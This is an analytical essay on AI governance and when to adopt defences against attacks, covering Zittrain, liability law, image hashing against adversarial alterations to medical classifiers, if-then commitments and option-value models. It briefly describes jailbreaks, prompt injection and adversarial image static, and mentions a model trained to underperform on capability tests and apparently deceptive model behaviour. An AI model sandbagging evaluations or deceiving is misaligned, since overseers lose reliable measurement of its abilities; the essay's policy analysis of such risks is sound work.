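Zittrain worried about the damage and also about how users would react. He expected them to give up open computers for closed devices whose makers decide which programs may run. *The Future of the Internet* (Zittrain, 2015), an essay that revisits the book, reports that app stores had spread across phones, tablets and PCs. These stores still allow a great deal of innovation, but companies such as Apple can exclude programs, and governments can pressure those companies. People who postpone security to keep a technology open may therefore lose that openness anyway.

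In a 2008 essay for Boston Review, Zittrain proposed relaxing strict end-to-end design. He suggested that internet providers could screen out viruses as a stopgap, and that a computer could have two separate parts, one for important files and another for experiments, with a reset button. The internet scholar Barbara van Schewick, in *Do we need a new generativity principle?*, replied that the end-to-end argument had never ruled out security inside the network. For example, if only the network can identify and stop a flood of traffic aimed at one server, the principle allows designers to put the defence there. By the same reasoning, an AI developer can't cite the 1984 paper as a reason to omit a protection that customers cannot add themselves.

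Ten years later Zittrain returned to the subject after the FBI asked everyone with a home internet router to restart it to clear out malicious software. In *From Westworld to Best World for the Internet of Things* (Zittrain, 2018), he took the episode as a sign of how unprepared people were to look after internet-connected household devices. The Berkman Klein Center at Harvard quotes his view that putting off security had been vital to the internet's expansion, but that "'later' doesn't mean 'never'". The blog post *The Island of Misfit Toys* (dshr, 2018) points out that two experts had by then been warning about insecure home routers for at least four years.

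Two of his proposals appear in Boing Boing's *island of misfit dropcams* (2018). Money from bonds would pay foundations to maintain products after their manufacturers had gone, and connected devices would have to keep working offline, so that a coffee maker could still make coffee. Both would let people deal with problems later, but someone has to secure the money before the manufacturer disappears and build in the offline mode before the coffee maker leaves the factory.

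### Why lawmakers might wait longer

Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, argue that lawmakers are far more likely to go wrong by acting rashly than by waiting too long. A legislature that hurries to regulate a changing technology will probably get the details wrong, and the statute will tend to stay in force because companies arrange their business around it and compliance staff gain an interest in keeping it. If a regulator lacks the expertise to judge the audits that a law requires, the paperwork may also create an appearance of oversight without much understanding.

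A large state's regulatory mistakes can spread beyond its borders. California's flammability rule for furniture became, in effect, a national standard, and potentially toxic flame retardants became common. The rule addressed a real danger, fire, but people understood the health risks of the retardants only later. A law that requires a particular AI defence could go wrong in the same way even if the attack it addresses is real.

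Their elevator example is less convincing. They write that a large body of case law and regulation grew up around early elevators to calm the public, but they do not show that it held elevators back. They would also rely on case law for AI.

Dickinson and Frazier prefer the common law, the rules that judges develop as they decide disputes. When an autonomous machine injures someone, a court can ask whether the design was defective, whether the warnings were adequate and whether the operator was careless. No legislature has to define the machine in advance. Lawsuits also reveal facts about failures that nobody could have predicted. Dickinson and Frazier would still accept narrow statutes with expiry dates for new risks that the courts can't handle, though they doubt politicians will write many.

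For attacks on AI, the main attraction of negligence law is that the standard of "reasonable care" can change without new legislation. A court might excuse a developer for missing an attack that nobody had described, but it could be much less forgiving once researchers had published the method and other companies had adopted a cheap defence.

The obvious objection to relying on courts is that they act only after someone has suffered harm. Dickinson and Frazier answer a related complaint, that courts are slow, by saying that slowness can be a virtue when the alternative is a lasting mistake, but that doesn't help the first victim. A better reply is that companies anticipate lawsuits, so the prospect of paying damages can persuade them to defend a system early. This works only when victims are likely to notice the attack, trace it to a company that should have prevented it, and collect the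 money. For example, an insurer won't sue if it mistakes fraud for ordinary classifier error.

Large potential losses weaken a company's incentive to take precautions, even when everyone can see the cause. Suppose a company worth $1 billion runs an agent that has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of letting attackers do $50 billion of damage. The expected damage is $50 million a year, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is $1 million a year. If a precaution that removed the risk cost $5 million a year, the company would save money by refusing it, even though the precaution would be worth ten times its price to society.

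Dickinson and Frazier mostly discuss accidents and false statements, where a court divides responsibility among a system's makers and users. An attack adds a third party, the attacker, who may be the most to blame and may never be found. The court also has to decide how much care the developer owed in guarding against someone else's deliberate act.

### Waiting for the technology to take shape

Dean Ball, the lead writer of the US government's AI Action Plan, favours waiting but concedes part of this objection. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in September 2025, he accepted that there is a case that markets, insurance and liability will not deal efficiently with very unlikely catastrophes. He also expects AI to keep advancing, and puts the chance of general superintelligence within 20 years at 80 to 90%.

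Ball's reason for waiting is that "regulation invites path dependency", meaning that an early rule shapes the choices available later. His example is open-source AI, which developers release for anyone to use and modify. It might prevent a few companies from gaining too much power, or it might be a terrible idea. A law that suppressed it today would settle the matter before anyone knew which. Ball would therefore allow small steps now and postpone the ambitious ones.

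He applied this view to two California bills. In 2024 he opposed SB 1047, which would have restricted the development and deployment of advanced models. In 2025 he supported its successor, SB 53, after being impressed by the abilities of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. So new evidence can persuade him to stop waiting, but SB 53 was also a lighter bill that focused on disclosure, so it is hard to tell how much the evidence contributed.

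Ball wants engineers to build safeguards rather than wait. To stop people making biological weapons, he favours several imperfect barriers, starting with checks by the companies that manufacture genetic material. If they screen only orders of more than 50 units, a buyer can order pieces of 49 and join them together. Ball would then rely on another barrier, monitoring for outbreaks. He calls such measures 95% solutions. If three barriers each stopped 95% of attempts and failed independently, only one attempt in 8,000 would get past them all. Attackers who study the barriers can look for a method that beats several at once, so the real protection would be weaker, though still better than a single barrier.

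Leicht reaches a similar position in *A Moving Target*, published in July 2025 just after the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. He opens with the fall of Singapore in the Second World War. The British had fortified it against an attack from the sea, but the Japanese came overland from the north. Leicht fears that comprehensive AI rules would be similarly misdirected, because he cannot yet tell whether a law should govern models, the systems built from them or the companies that make them.

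He still rejects a moratorium, because events might suddenly require a law. He also supports measures that remain useful however the technology develops, including reporting requirements, protection for whistleblowers, outside testing and work on society's resilience. He thinks these measures are too small to solve the problem, but worth having.

All four of these writers would delay comprehensive statutes, but none of them tells engineers to postpone defences. Ball asks for technical barriers now, and Leicht's call for resilience supports the same approach. Dickinson and Frazier leave the timing of defences to companies, which would face lawsuits if they were careless. Zittrain's original principle does support delaying defences, but he already asked for exceptions in the book where he named it.

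Leicht also explains why it is hard to know when to stop waiting. Regulators can see where companies build large clusters of chips, but this doesn't show them what kind of AI is coming, because the same chips can run many kinds. They could wait for visible effects on jobs, growth or safety, but a new training method may increase a system's abilities so suddenly that those effects appear too late. He also distrusts laws that take effect only when a model passes some test. He wants a reliable way to recognise when a technical approach has settled enough to regulate, but admits that he does not have one.

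## The case for small steps that can be undone

People who can't tell when to stop waiting may still be able to act if they can easily undo the action. Finlayson and colleagues took roughly this position in 2019, when they recommended "incremental defensive steps" for the short term, such as the image fingerprint.

### A fingerprint for each photograph

The fingerprint is a hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file's contents. One common method turns a file of any size into 64 letters and digits. The same file always produces the same string, but changing a single pixel in an image produces a completely different one.

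In the mole example, the camera would calculate the hash as soon as it took the photograph and send it to a store that the dermatologist could not edit. When the photograph reached the insurer, software would calculate the hash again from the file about to enter the classifier. If the two hashes differed, the file had changed since capture, and an investigator could ask why.

In 2019, Finlayson and colleagues suggested extending the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments, which already enforce good practice in US hospital laboratories, to cover measures such as the hash. The rules did not require it at the time. Hospitals would need systems that could capture the hashes and store them securely, but Finlayson and colleagues describe medical computer systems as notoriously difficult to update.

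The check works well against anyone who edits a file after capture, such as the dermatologist who adds static or a drug company that adds noise to the "after" pictures in a clinical trial so that an algorithm measures an improvement. It could also protect doctors if an insurer altered eye images to avoid paying for surgery. A clinic that had kept its own hashes could prove the alteration, provided the insurer had to disclose the file its classifier received.

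Hashing an image at capture doesn't prevent manipulation before or during capture. Researchers have fooled image classifiers by rotating a picture to a particular angle, and a dermatologist can hold the camera at any angle. Finlayson and colleagues call this an ethical grey zone. A dermatologist could also take ten unaltered photographs of a benign mole, try them on a copy of the classifier and submit one it rated malignant. If each photograph had an independent 5% chance of a wrong rating, the chance of at least one would be $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. The real figure would be lower, because the classifier probably rates photographs of the same mole all correctly or all wrongly, but all ten would have valid hashes.

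Text is even harder to protect this way. In a hypothetical example from the 2019 article, a program that estimates a patient's risk of opioid abuse changes its answer from high to low when the doctor writes "lumbago" instead of "back pain" and "alcohol dependence" instead of "alcohol abuse". A hash of that record would still match, because the doctor did type those words. Strategically chosen billing codes would pass for the same reason.

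The hash also raises alarms about harmless changes. Software often recompresses images to save space, which alters the file's data but leaves the picture looking the same. Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 photographs a month, of which hospital software recompresses 200 and dishonest doctors alter four. The insurer gets 204 alarms, about one in fifty of which is real, and its staff may soon stop checking them. The hospital could calculate the hash after compression, but the check would then miss any alteration made before that point. A looser fingerprint that ignored invisible changes might also miss the attacker's static, which is designed to be invisible.

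So even this modest step assumes that the attacker edits files after capture and controls neither the camera nor the store of hashes. If that threat model turns out to be wrong, the insurer can switch off the comparison without harming the photographs. A law that made every clinic buy new cameras would be harder to undo, because the clinics would already have spent the money.

### Corrections that look like tampering

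Slee objected that the hash would also stop doctors from working around a machine's mistakes. He worried that insurers would judge doctors by how accurately they entered data, and that doctors would lose a way to resist systems designed to reduce payments. In his view, anyone who treats billing as a security problem, with the doctor as the most likely attacker, has already taken the insurer's side in a dispute.

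He has a point about whose threat model this is, but the hash would block fewer workarounds than he suggests. Finlayson and colleagues imagine a doctor who is certain her patient needs a powerful painkiller and types phrases chosen to get the prescription past an insurer's algorithm. A hash would not prevent that. It would stop a doctor from brightening a badly lit photograph or cropping out a ruler that confused the classifier, but such edits are probably a small share of the corrections doctors make. His objection would be much stronger if insurers later locked the written record after the first entry.

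An insurer could reduce the problem by accepting altered images if the doctor also sent the original and explained the change. Doctors would keep their discretion but have some extra paperwork, and investigators would still see what had happened.

### Laws with an end date or a late start

An insurer can stop using a hash more easily than a legislature can repeal a law. Dickinson and Frazier would rather leave most AI issues to the courts, but they describe three ways to make a statute less permanent if lawmakers decide to write one.

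A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Supporters then have to show that the law deserves to continue, whereas normally opponents would have to gather enough votes to repeal it. A sunrise clause delays the start of a law until some condition is met, such as the regulator having enough experts to judge the documents it will receive. A statute can also require a retrospective review, which checks whether the rule reduced the harm and what other effects it had. Lawmakers have to specify in advance who will do the review, what the reviewers will measure, and which findings would lead to changes.

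A law on image hashes could take effect once a regulator had tested a secure store for the hashes, require a review after three years, and expire after five.

Reviewers would find it hard to tell whether the check was needed. If insurers found no altered photographs in three years, the check might have deterred dishonest doctors, or there might have been none to deter. Investigators could test the check by submitting altered photographs, but that would show only whether it worked. A sunset clause also takes effect on a fixed date, so a protection could lapse just as attackers were becoming interested. Opponents could stop a law with a sunrise clause from ever taking effect by refusing to fund the regulator.

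Dickinson and Frazier themselves have doubts about politicians, because these tools require legislators to pay for evaluations, revisit old decisions and explain changes that may look like backtracking, while voters tend to reward visible action. Dickinson and Frazier also warn that a badly designed review can become "mere bureaucratic pageantry".

### Safeguards that wait for a trigger

Lawmakers and companies can also require safeguards when an AI model has a dangerous capability. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop this idea, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Under an if-then commitment, a model with capability X must have safeguards Y in place, and the developer will delay the model if they are not ready.

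In his worked example, the trigger is a model that could advise a malicious person on making a chemical or biological weapon. This person might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. The model meets the trigger if its advice would give them a substantial chance, say more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer may then offer the model only in ways that would reliably stop a determined person from extracting such advice, and must store it where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal the weights. A developer that can't meet these conditions should not deploy or keep the model.

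The first condition requires a defence against adversarial attacks. People can often "jailbreak" a language model by wording a request so that it breaks its own rules. Under the commitment, the developer would need a strong defence against this before releasing a dangerous model, whether or not anyone had yet attacked it. One way to judge the defence is to have a red team, a group that plays the attacker, try to get past it, and to approve the defence only if the team fails.

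This commitment makes agreement possible between people with very different forecasts. People who expect the capability to arrive soon get serious safeguards soon, while those who expect it never to arrive have agreed to little more than regular tests. The commitment also helps engineers plan, because they know which defence they must finish before the trigger arrives.

But someone has to work out when a model has reached the trigger. The most informative experiment would be to give novices a laboratory and the model and see whether they could make a weapon, but nobody should run that experiment. Testers can use harmless substitutes, but these experiments are slow and expensive. In 2024 testers usually asked the model questions that were easier than the real task. A model that did badly was probably far from the trigger, but one that did well might have been too, so such tests become less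 useful as models improve. Karnofsky suggests leaving a buffer by applying the safeguards when a model seems close to the trigger.

Leicht thinks measurement is the weak point of any law built this way. If the trigger is vague, such as the judgment of an expert panel, companies won't know when the law will apply to them. If it is a specific test, they can manipulate the result, for example by training a highly capable model to do badly so that it escapes the law. Leicht adds that a legislator who passes a conditional law has nothing to show for it until the condition is met, which may be years later or never.

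*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates the trouble with vague triggers. It describes commitments that someone might have written in 2020, including a pause if AI showed what looked like deceptive behaviour, and argues that models have since met or nearly met the conditions. Such conditions are easy to choose in hindsight, and nobody had promised to pause. Still, a company that had promised this could now argue at length about what "looks like" deception.

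For many attacks, the trigger for adding a safeguard can be a change in how people use the system, which is easier to observe than what the model could do in the wrong hands. A company could promise that a person will approve each transfer if its agent gains permission to send payments. The company decides what the agent can access, so it can check the trigger by looking at a list of permissions. An insurer could likewise promise to start checking a sample of laboratory results once its classifier approves operations without a person looking at the photographs.

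Karnofsky says if-then commitments suit risks that people must prevent, and are a poor fit for harm that builds up over many small incidents. Billing fraud is mostly the second kind. He also notes that voluntary commitments can include an escape clause that lets a company stop complying if a competitor without such limits is about to overtake it. The clause makes the promise easy to undo, but at the moment when outsiders may most want the company to keep it. Anthropic, one of the early adopters, has since revised its commitments.

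### Choosing what a rule applies to

A rule can also go out of date when the technology it names changes. Many proposals for AI laws use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies to a model. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that this is a poor target.

Their main example is o1, a model that OpenAI released in September 2024, the same month California's governor vetoed SB 1047. OpenAI had trained it to reason before answering, and it performed better when it had more computing power to do so after training. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at mathematics and coding but would almost certainly have escaped the bill's threshold. The threshold is also hard to define, because it is unclear whether engineers who restart a failed training run from an earlier point should count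 the repeated work twice, or whether they should include the computation another model used to write the training data.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the rules to companies instead. Their sample wording covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced general AI. Legislators can follow a company's spending more easily than the details of its training methods, and they would probably need to revise the figure less often. There would also be no need to decide when a modified model counts as a new one, because the company could report regularly on everything it was training, storing or deploying.

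A company-wide duty to monitor attacks is a fairly good safeguard because it could survive several changes in how companies build AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention jailbreaks and prompt injection as constantly changing risks. They argue that a widely used system needs continuous monitoring because no model is safe in itself.

A company might try to avoid the rule by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related firms as one, and that with so few companies at the frontier, the trick would be obvious. They admit they have no very good way to regulate dangerous capabilities that spread to smaller developers, though they would invest heavily in making critical infrastructure more resilient.

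They also leave out narrow systems, such as those that classify images or process insurance claims, so their proposal would not cover the mole classifier. The choice of target also does not make a rule small or reversible. The same spending trigger could lead to a duty to publish a few documents or to oversight as intensive as that of a nuclear power station.

### Approving changes in advance

Safety rules can make a defence hard to change, even when everyone agrees that it needs changing. A company that must resubmit a medical device for approval after each significant software change may put off repairs. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a partial solution, the predetermined change control plan.

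According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their likely effects. The agency reviews this plan with the original application. If it approves, the manufacturer can later make any change listed in the plan without a new application.

Suppose a developer sells the mole classifier to doctors as a diagnostic device. In its plan, the developer might commit to retraining the classifier every three months on newly discovered kinds of static, and to releasing the new version only if accuracy on ordinary photographs does not fall. If the FDA accepted that plan, the developer could respond to new attacks of this kind in weeks.

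The protection covers only changes the developer foresaw. Changes outside the plan still need FDA review, as StarFish Medical's *Understanding the FDA's New PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software* points out. If attackers switched to putting stickers on the lens and the best defence was a second camera, the plan for retraining would not help. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance also sets out which modifications still require a new submission. The guidance is easy to revise, partly because it has little legal force. The law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the FDA's statement that such documents create no legally enforceable responsibilities.

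Rules that are easy to change also have drawbacks. Reuel and Undheim (2024), in *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, support flexible regulation but warn that it can lead to weak oversight, hurried analysis and uncertainty for businesses, and give industry more chances to shape the rules in its favour. They suggest regular review dates, and periods when companies may follow either the old rule or the new one. Uncertainty matters most for defences that take years to build, because a company is unlikely to start a five-year project to meet a requirement that may be dropped after three.

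### Radical optionality

All these tools make particular rules easier to change. In April 2026, two researchers at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) proposed something broader. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now, while quickly building the ability to regulate well if they need to. They rest the argument on four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that someone will develop transformative AI within ten years, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
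2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what benefits and risks they will bring, or how best to manage them.
3. A technology with such large civilian and military uses will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Governments need years to build the institutions for that oversight, so they can't wait until the technology arrives.

Winter and Bullock do not defend the first assumption in the essay, and a reader who rejects it has much less reason to accept the rest. The fourth assumption applies the lead-time argument for early defences to a regulator instead of a data centre.

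One proposal is for governments to build the capacity to regulate AI before deciding whether to use it. A government could hire experts, learn how to test models and set up secure ways to receive information without telling any company how to build its systems. If serious risks appeared, it could act competently, and if AI stopped improving, it would mostly have wasted some public money. The hope is to preserve option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known.

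Many of their measures would give governments more information. They distinguish transparency rules, which make companies publish documents, from reporting rules, which make companies tell a government agency things too sensitive to publish. They would then add independent audits. They also want legal protection for employees who report serious dangers even when no law has been broken, and better sharing of information within governments and between allies. Much of this resembles the process rules that Casper and colleagues favour.

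Other measures would build expertise and improve security. Governments would pay experts more and recruit them faster, perhaps with a reserve corps for emergencies. They would fund public bodies and independent organisations to test models. They would also write detailed voluntary standards for protecting model weights and research secrets from theft, since a government can't control the use of a system that a foreign state has already stolen.

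Finally, Winter and Bullock want laws that leave room for change. They would let an agency update definitions such as "frontier model", because legislatures act too slowly. SB 1047, for example, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model, and had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. For similar reasons, they oppose a broad federal ban on state AI laws before Congress has decided what should replace them. Such a ban can also create lock-in, since Congress might find it as hard to repeal as any other law.

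### What the measures would cost

Winter and Bullock claim that their programme would place only "negligible burdens" on AI companies, and that taxpayers would bear most of the cost. They think governments should be willing to spend almost unlimited money, effort and political capital on it. They argue that even a 5% chance of some improvement would justify a measure many times over.

If a measure costs $C$ and has a 5% chance of producing a benefit $B$, it is worth buying when $0.05B > C$, so the benefit has to be more than 20 times the cost. That may be easy to satisfy when something as important as an industrial revolution is at stake. But the calculation assumes that a failed measure only wastes money. A government database of companies' security arrangements would also be a valuable target for spies. If there were a 5% chance of a leak that did as much harm as the measure could do good,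 the expected harm would cancel the expected benefit, and the measure would not be worth its cost. Few people understand these systems, and spending more can't quickly increase their number. Winter and Bullock say that both the US and the EU already struggle to hire them.

The claim about companies is most convincing for reporting. Under a rule that the US government proposed and later abandoned, about five companies would each have had to send an email every few months. The work would have been in preparing the contents, which included safety test results and details of how the company protected its weights. Companies that already collect this information would have had little extra work, and Winter and Bullock report that none of the affected companies objected to the basic idea.

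Other items would be more burdensome. Winter and Bullock describe audits as "not quite as light-touch" and concede that badly designed reporting rules could become burdensome. They propose voluntary security standards, but suggest requiring compliance from companies that want federal contracts. A demanding standard could be very expensive for a company that depended on those contracts. *LawAI's Radical Optionality* (2026), the institute's announcement of the essay, acknowledges that some safety measures hinder innovation, but argues that the recommended ones would not do so significantly.

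The low estimate also depends on covering very few companies. If each report costs $10,000 to prepare, five companies filing quarterly would spend a total of $200,000 a year. If 5,000 hospitals and insurers had to file the same reports about attacks on their agents, the total would be $200 million a year, which might still be worth paying but would no longer be negligible.

### Who decides when to use the powers

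Winter and Bullock answer four objections to their proposals, including that a government with new tools to regulate may look for reasons to use them. They accept that they can't rule this out, and rely on elected politicians to supervise the agencies. They add that most of their measures would give agencies knowledge rather than power over companies. That is true of hiring and testing, but less true of letting an agency decide which companies a law covers.

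Another objection is that flexible rules weaken democracy, because agencies can change them with less public debate. Winter and Bullock agree that there is a conflict, but argue that an unprepared government might take much less democratic measures in a crisis. They leave broader emergency powers out of their proposals because those powers could be abused. They cite the US Department of War's dispute with Anthropic as an example, in which the government seemed to them to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries to punish a domestic company.

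They also consider whether private regulators could do the job instead. They see advantages, but even the proposals they discuss, including one by Ball, need a competent public office to license and supervise the private regulators.

None of these answers explains when the government should stop preparing and start regulating. Winter and Bullock say it should act when it becomes clear that some risk is intolerable, but people who disagree about AI will disagree about when that has become clear. Bullock (2026) acknowledges this in a shorter version of the argument. One reader replied that deciding when to use the option was the harder problem. Another doubted that US agencies could keep expert staff after a Supreme Court ruling that June, which by that reader's account let the president fire members of the Federal Trade Commission at will.

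Creating the regulator may also be hard to undo. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) recommends that companies publish rough safety commitments early and improve them with experience, much as they do with software. He is married to the president of Anthropic, so he has a stake in how such commitments are judged. But he warns that governments can't easily copy this method. Each change to a law means another political fight, and so does taking away an agency's power to make rules. A flexible rule may therefore depend on an agency that is difficult to remove.

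Karnofsky suggests creating institutes that can hire experts and publish advice but cannot enforce anything, and giving them more power later if they earn enough credibility. Such institutes would be easier to reverse than a full regulator, but the legislature would have to pass another law before they could enforce anything. According to Winter and Bullock, only 27 bills passed by Congress became law in 2023.

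## What the choice depends on: a worked model

Two people can agree on how likely an attack is and still disagree about whether to defend against it now. The following model shows how this can happen. Its numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

Suppose an insurer is deciding whether to add a safeguard to its mole classifier. Adding it now costs $c$. With probability $p$, an attack comes in the form the engineers expected, and the safeguard stops it. Otherwise the insurer eventually pays $u$ to remove the safeguard. If the insurer waits instead and the expected attack comes, it loses $L$ and then pays $r$ to build the right defence.

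On average, acting now costs $c + (1-p)u$ and waiting costs $p(L + r)$. An attack in some unexpected form would do the same damage either way, and the insurer would have to build another defence afterwards, so those costs cancel out. Acting now is therefore cheaper when

$$c + (1-p)u < p(L + r)$$

Solving for $p$ gives the break-even probability, above which the insurer should act:

$$p^* = \frac{c + u}{L + r + u}$$

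In every row below, the safeguard costs 10 to add now and 30 to build after an attack.

| Case | Cost of removal, $u$ | Loss from an attack, $L$ | Break-even, $p^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to remove, modest loss | 60 | 20 | 64% |
| Easy to remove, modest loss | 10 | 20 | 33% |
| Hard to remove, severe loss | 60 | 500 | 12% |

The probability $p$ is lower than the chance of an attack, because the engineers must also have guessed the attack's form correctly. If the insurer is 80% sure that someone will attack, and thinks an attack would have a 50% chance of taking the expected form, $p$ is 40%. The insurer should then wait in the first case and act in the other two.

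The first case supports waiting. People who prefer to wait are usually thinking of statutes, which are hard to repeal, and of attacks that do limited damage. Under those conditions, an insurer needs to be fairly confident in its threat model before it spends anything.

In the second case, the threat is the same but the safeguard is easier to remove, which is what people who favour small steps want. The insurer can now act even on a guess that is probably wrong. The third case favours early defence. An attack could cost 500, so even a safeguard that is hard to remove is worth adding at odds of one in eight. Making it easier to remove would lower the break-even from 12% to 4%, but few people's estimates of $p$ fall between those figures, so this would rarely change the decision.

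The model also shows why engineers and lawmakers may need different answers. Suppose a successful attack costs society 500, but the company bears only 20 of that. The company will wait unless $p$ is above 64%, although society would benefit from the safeguard if $p$ is above 12%. That gap is a reason to make the safeguard compulsory. But if a law would cost 300 to undo, it is worth passing only if $p$ is above 37%. If $p$ is 30%, society would therefore benefit from the safeguard but not from a law requiring it.

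### What the model leaves out

Few safeguards stop an attack every time. If the easily removed safeguard stopped the expected attack only half the time, its break-even would rise from 33% to 57%. So a small step that is cheap to undo may still not be worth buying if it does little. Some measures, such as laboratory checks on removed moles, have a higher $p$ because they work against several forms of attack, so the insurer could be wrong about the method and still have the right safeguard.

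The loss may also grow while the insurer waits. If the number of clinics using the classifier doubled every year, an attack three years later could do eight times the damage. Raising the loss from 20 to 160 would lower the first break-even from 64% to 28%. But the safeguard would be spreading through the same clinics, and if the cost of removing it also rose eightfold, to 480, the break-even would be 73%. Rapid growth is therefore a reason to act early only if the potential loss grows faster than the cost of correcting a mistake.

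The insurer could also learn about the threat without suffering an attack. With $p$ at 40% in the first case, acting now costs 46 on average and waiting costs 20. If researchers could find out in time whether the expected attack was coming, the insurer would build the safeguard only when it needed it, at an average cost of 4, so the research would be worth up to 16. If, half the time, the attack came before the researchers finished, the research would be worth 8, which is still almost as much as the price of the safeguard.

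### Choices that are hard to reverse

In the 1970s, economists studying wilderness preservation worked out the value of learning before committing. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered land that someone could develop now or later but not restore afterwards.

For example, suppose a dam is worth 100. The valley it would flood is worth either 40 or 140, with equal odds, and people will know which in a year. The valley's average value is 90, so comparing averages favours building the dam now. Waiting a year would lower the dam's value to 95, but the builders could then choose based on what the valley is worth. They would build if it is worth 40 and keep the valley if it is worth 140, for an average of 117.5. If they waited but learned nothing, they would build the dam and get 95. The difference of 22.5 is what Arrow and Fisher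 called quasi-option value, and it exists even for someone who doesn't dislike risk.

The French economist Claude Henry described the same premium in 1974 and called it option value. The OECD defines quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It depends on uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn, so this reason for waiting disappears if nobody expects to know more next year.

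Dixit and Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. If a company can't recover the money it spends on a factory, it should usually build only when it expects more than a small profit, because building gives up the chance to wait for better information. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how companies adopt AI, adds running a pilot as a third option between building and waiting. A company that runs a pilot learns something about its own needs and keeps the larger decision open, whereas one that only waits develops no skills of its own.

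Option value can favour regulating early, although people sometimes cite it as if it always favoured waiting. In the wilderness example, it favours restricting the developer to protect the valley. Whether it favours acting or waiting depends on what is irreversible. The OECD notes that both the cost of a policy and the benefits it protects can be irreversible. If a law makes every clinic buy special cameras, nobody can recover the money when the threat model proves wrong. Nor can a later law undo the harm if a clinic removes a patient's healthy tissue or a foreign state copies a model's weights.

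Irreversibility is therefore a reason both to avoid hasty rules and to prevent irreparable harm. In the insurer's model, $u$ measures the first concern and $L$ the second. The break-even approaches 100% as $u$ grows without limit, and zero as $L$ does. When both are large, calling for "flexibility" doesn't settle the matter, because decision-makers still have to compare the two. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* cites earlier research warning that a delay counts as an option only if the possible loss is bounded and the decision-maker will be able to act later. A government that waits for evidence but could not pass a law when it came would not meet the second condition.

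### How fast to adopt a risky technology

Economists have recently applied these ideas to AI, but mostly to decide how quickly to adopt it rather than when to defend it. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy of many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster. If that happens, some sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back. The damage is proportional to the technology's abilities, because a more capable technology does more harm when misused.

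Society learns about the danger simply by watching time pass without a disaster. If $\mu$ is the probability that a disaster is coming and $\lambda$ is the rate at which it would arrive, the belief changes according to

$$\dot{\mu} = -\lambda\mu(1-\mu)$$

In their numerical example, the probability that a disaster will ever happen starts at 20%, and if one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. Twenty years without a disaster would reduce the probability to about 8%, and forty to about 3%. Half the sectors using the technology would be unable to abandon it, and the yearly damage would be one to five times a sector's output.

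The best policy is to adopt the technology slowly at first and then faster as confidence grows, starting with the sectors where it could do the least harm. In the example, full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%. Under the model's formula, the first sectors adopt the technology sooner when it improves faster, after about 9 years instead of 18, but the last ones adopt it much later.

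In the model, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly, because its potential damage also grows faster and because a few years' delay loses relatively little of the benefit when most of it lies far in the future. Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster improvement is instead a reason to adopt sooner in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output.

These results give only limited support to early rules about attacks. Acemoglu and Lensman study delay as the precaution, and their planner can end the delay at any moment for free. In the insurer's model, that would make $u$ zero and reduce the first break-even to 20%, but a real law would be harder to lift. They also assume that nobody can make the technology safer, and note that faster adoption might be better if regulation or something else could prevent misuse. A working safeguard would then be an alternative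 to delay.

Their results on private companies are easier to apply. Companies that pay for only part of the damage adopt the technology too quickly, and sometimes in the wrong sectors first. For example, AI that produces disinformation might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. A tax at the same rate in every sector can slow adoption but cannot correct its order. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a regulator can improve the outcome by banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until a set date, while letting companies in other sectors choose when to adopt it. A regulator might, for instance, let agents draft letters immediately but keep them out of hospital prescribing for several years.

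Such restrictions still need care. In simulations described in *Evolutionary game theory* (Han, 2023), companies raced to develop AI and could move faster by skipping safety checks. Punishing every company that took risks stifled useful innovation when the benefit of speed outweighed the danger.

### Learning by waiting and learning by use

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the planner learns at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, had pointed out that Arrow and Fisher's result relied on a similar assumption, which they called independent learning. This assumption is plausible for a valley whose value becomes clear with time, but less plausible for a technology whose faults appear only in use.

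*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) shows how much the choice depends on whether a planner can learn about harm and then withdraw the system. Suppose a system brings a benefit of 10 a year but has a 40% chance of also doing 30 a year in damage. Its expected value is $10 - 12 = -2$ a year, so a planner who could learn nothing would reject it. But if a year of use would reveal the damage, and the planner could then withdraw the system, a trial would be worthwhile. The planner would lose 2 on average in the first year, then have a 60% chance of gaining 10 in the second, for an expected total of 4.

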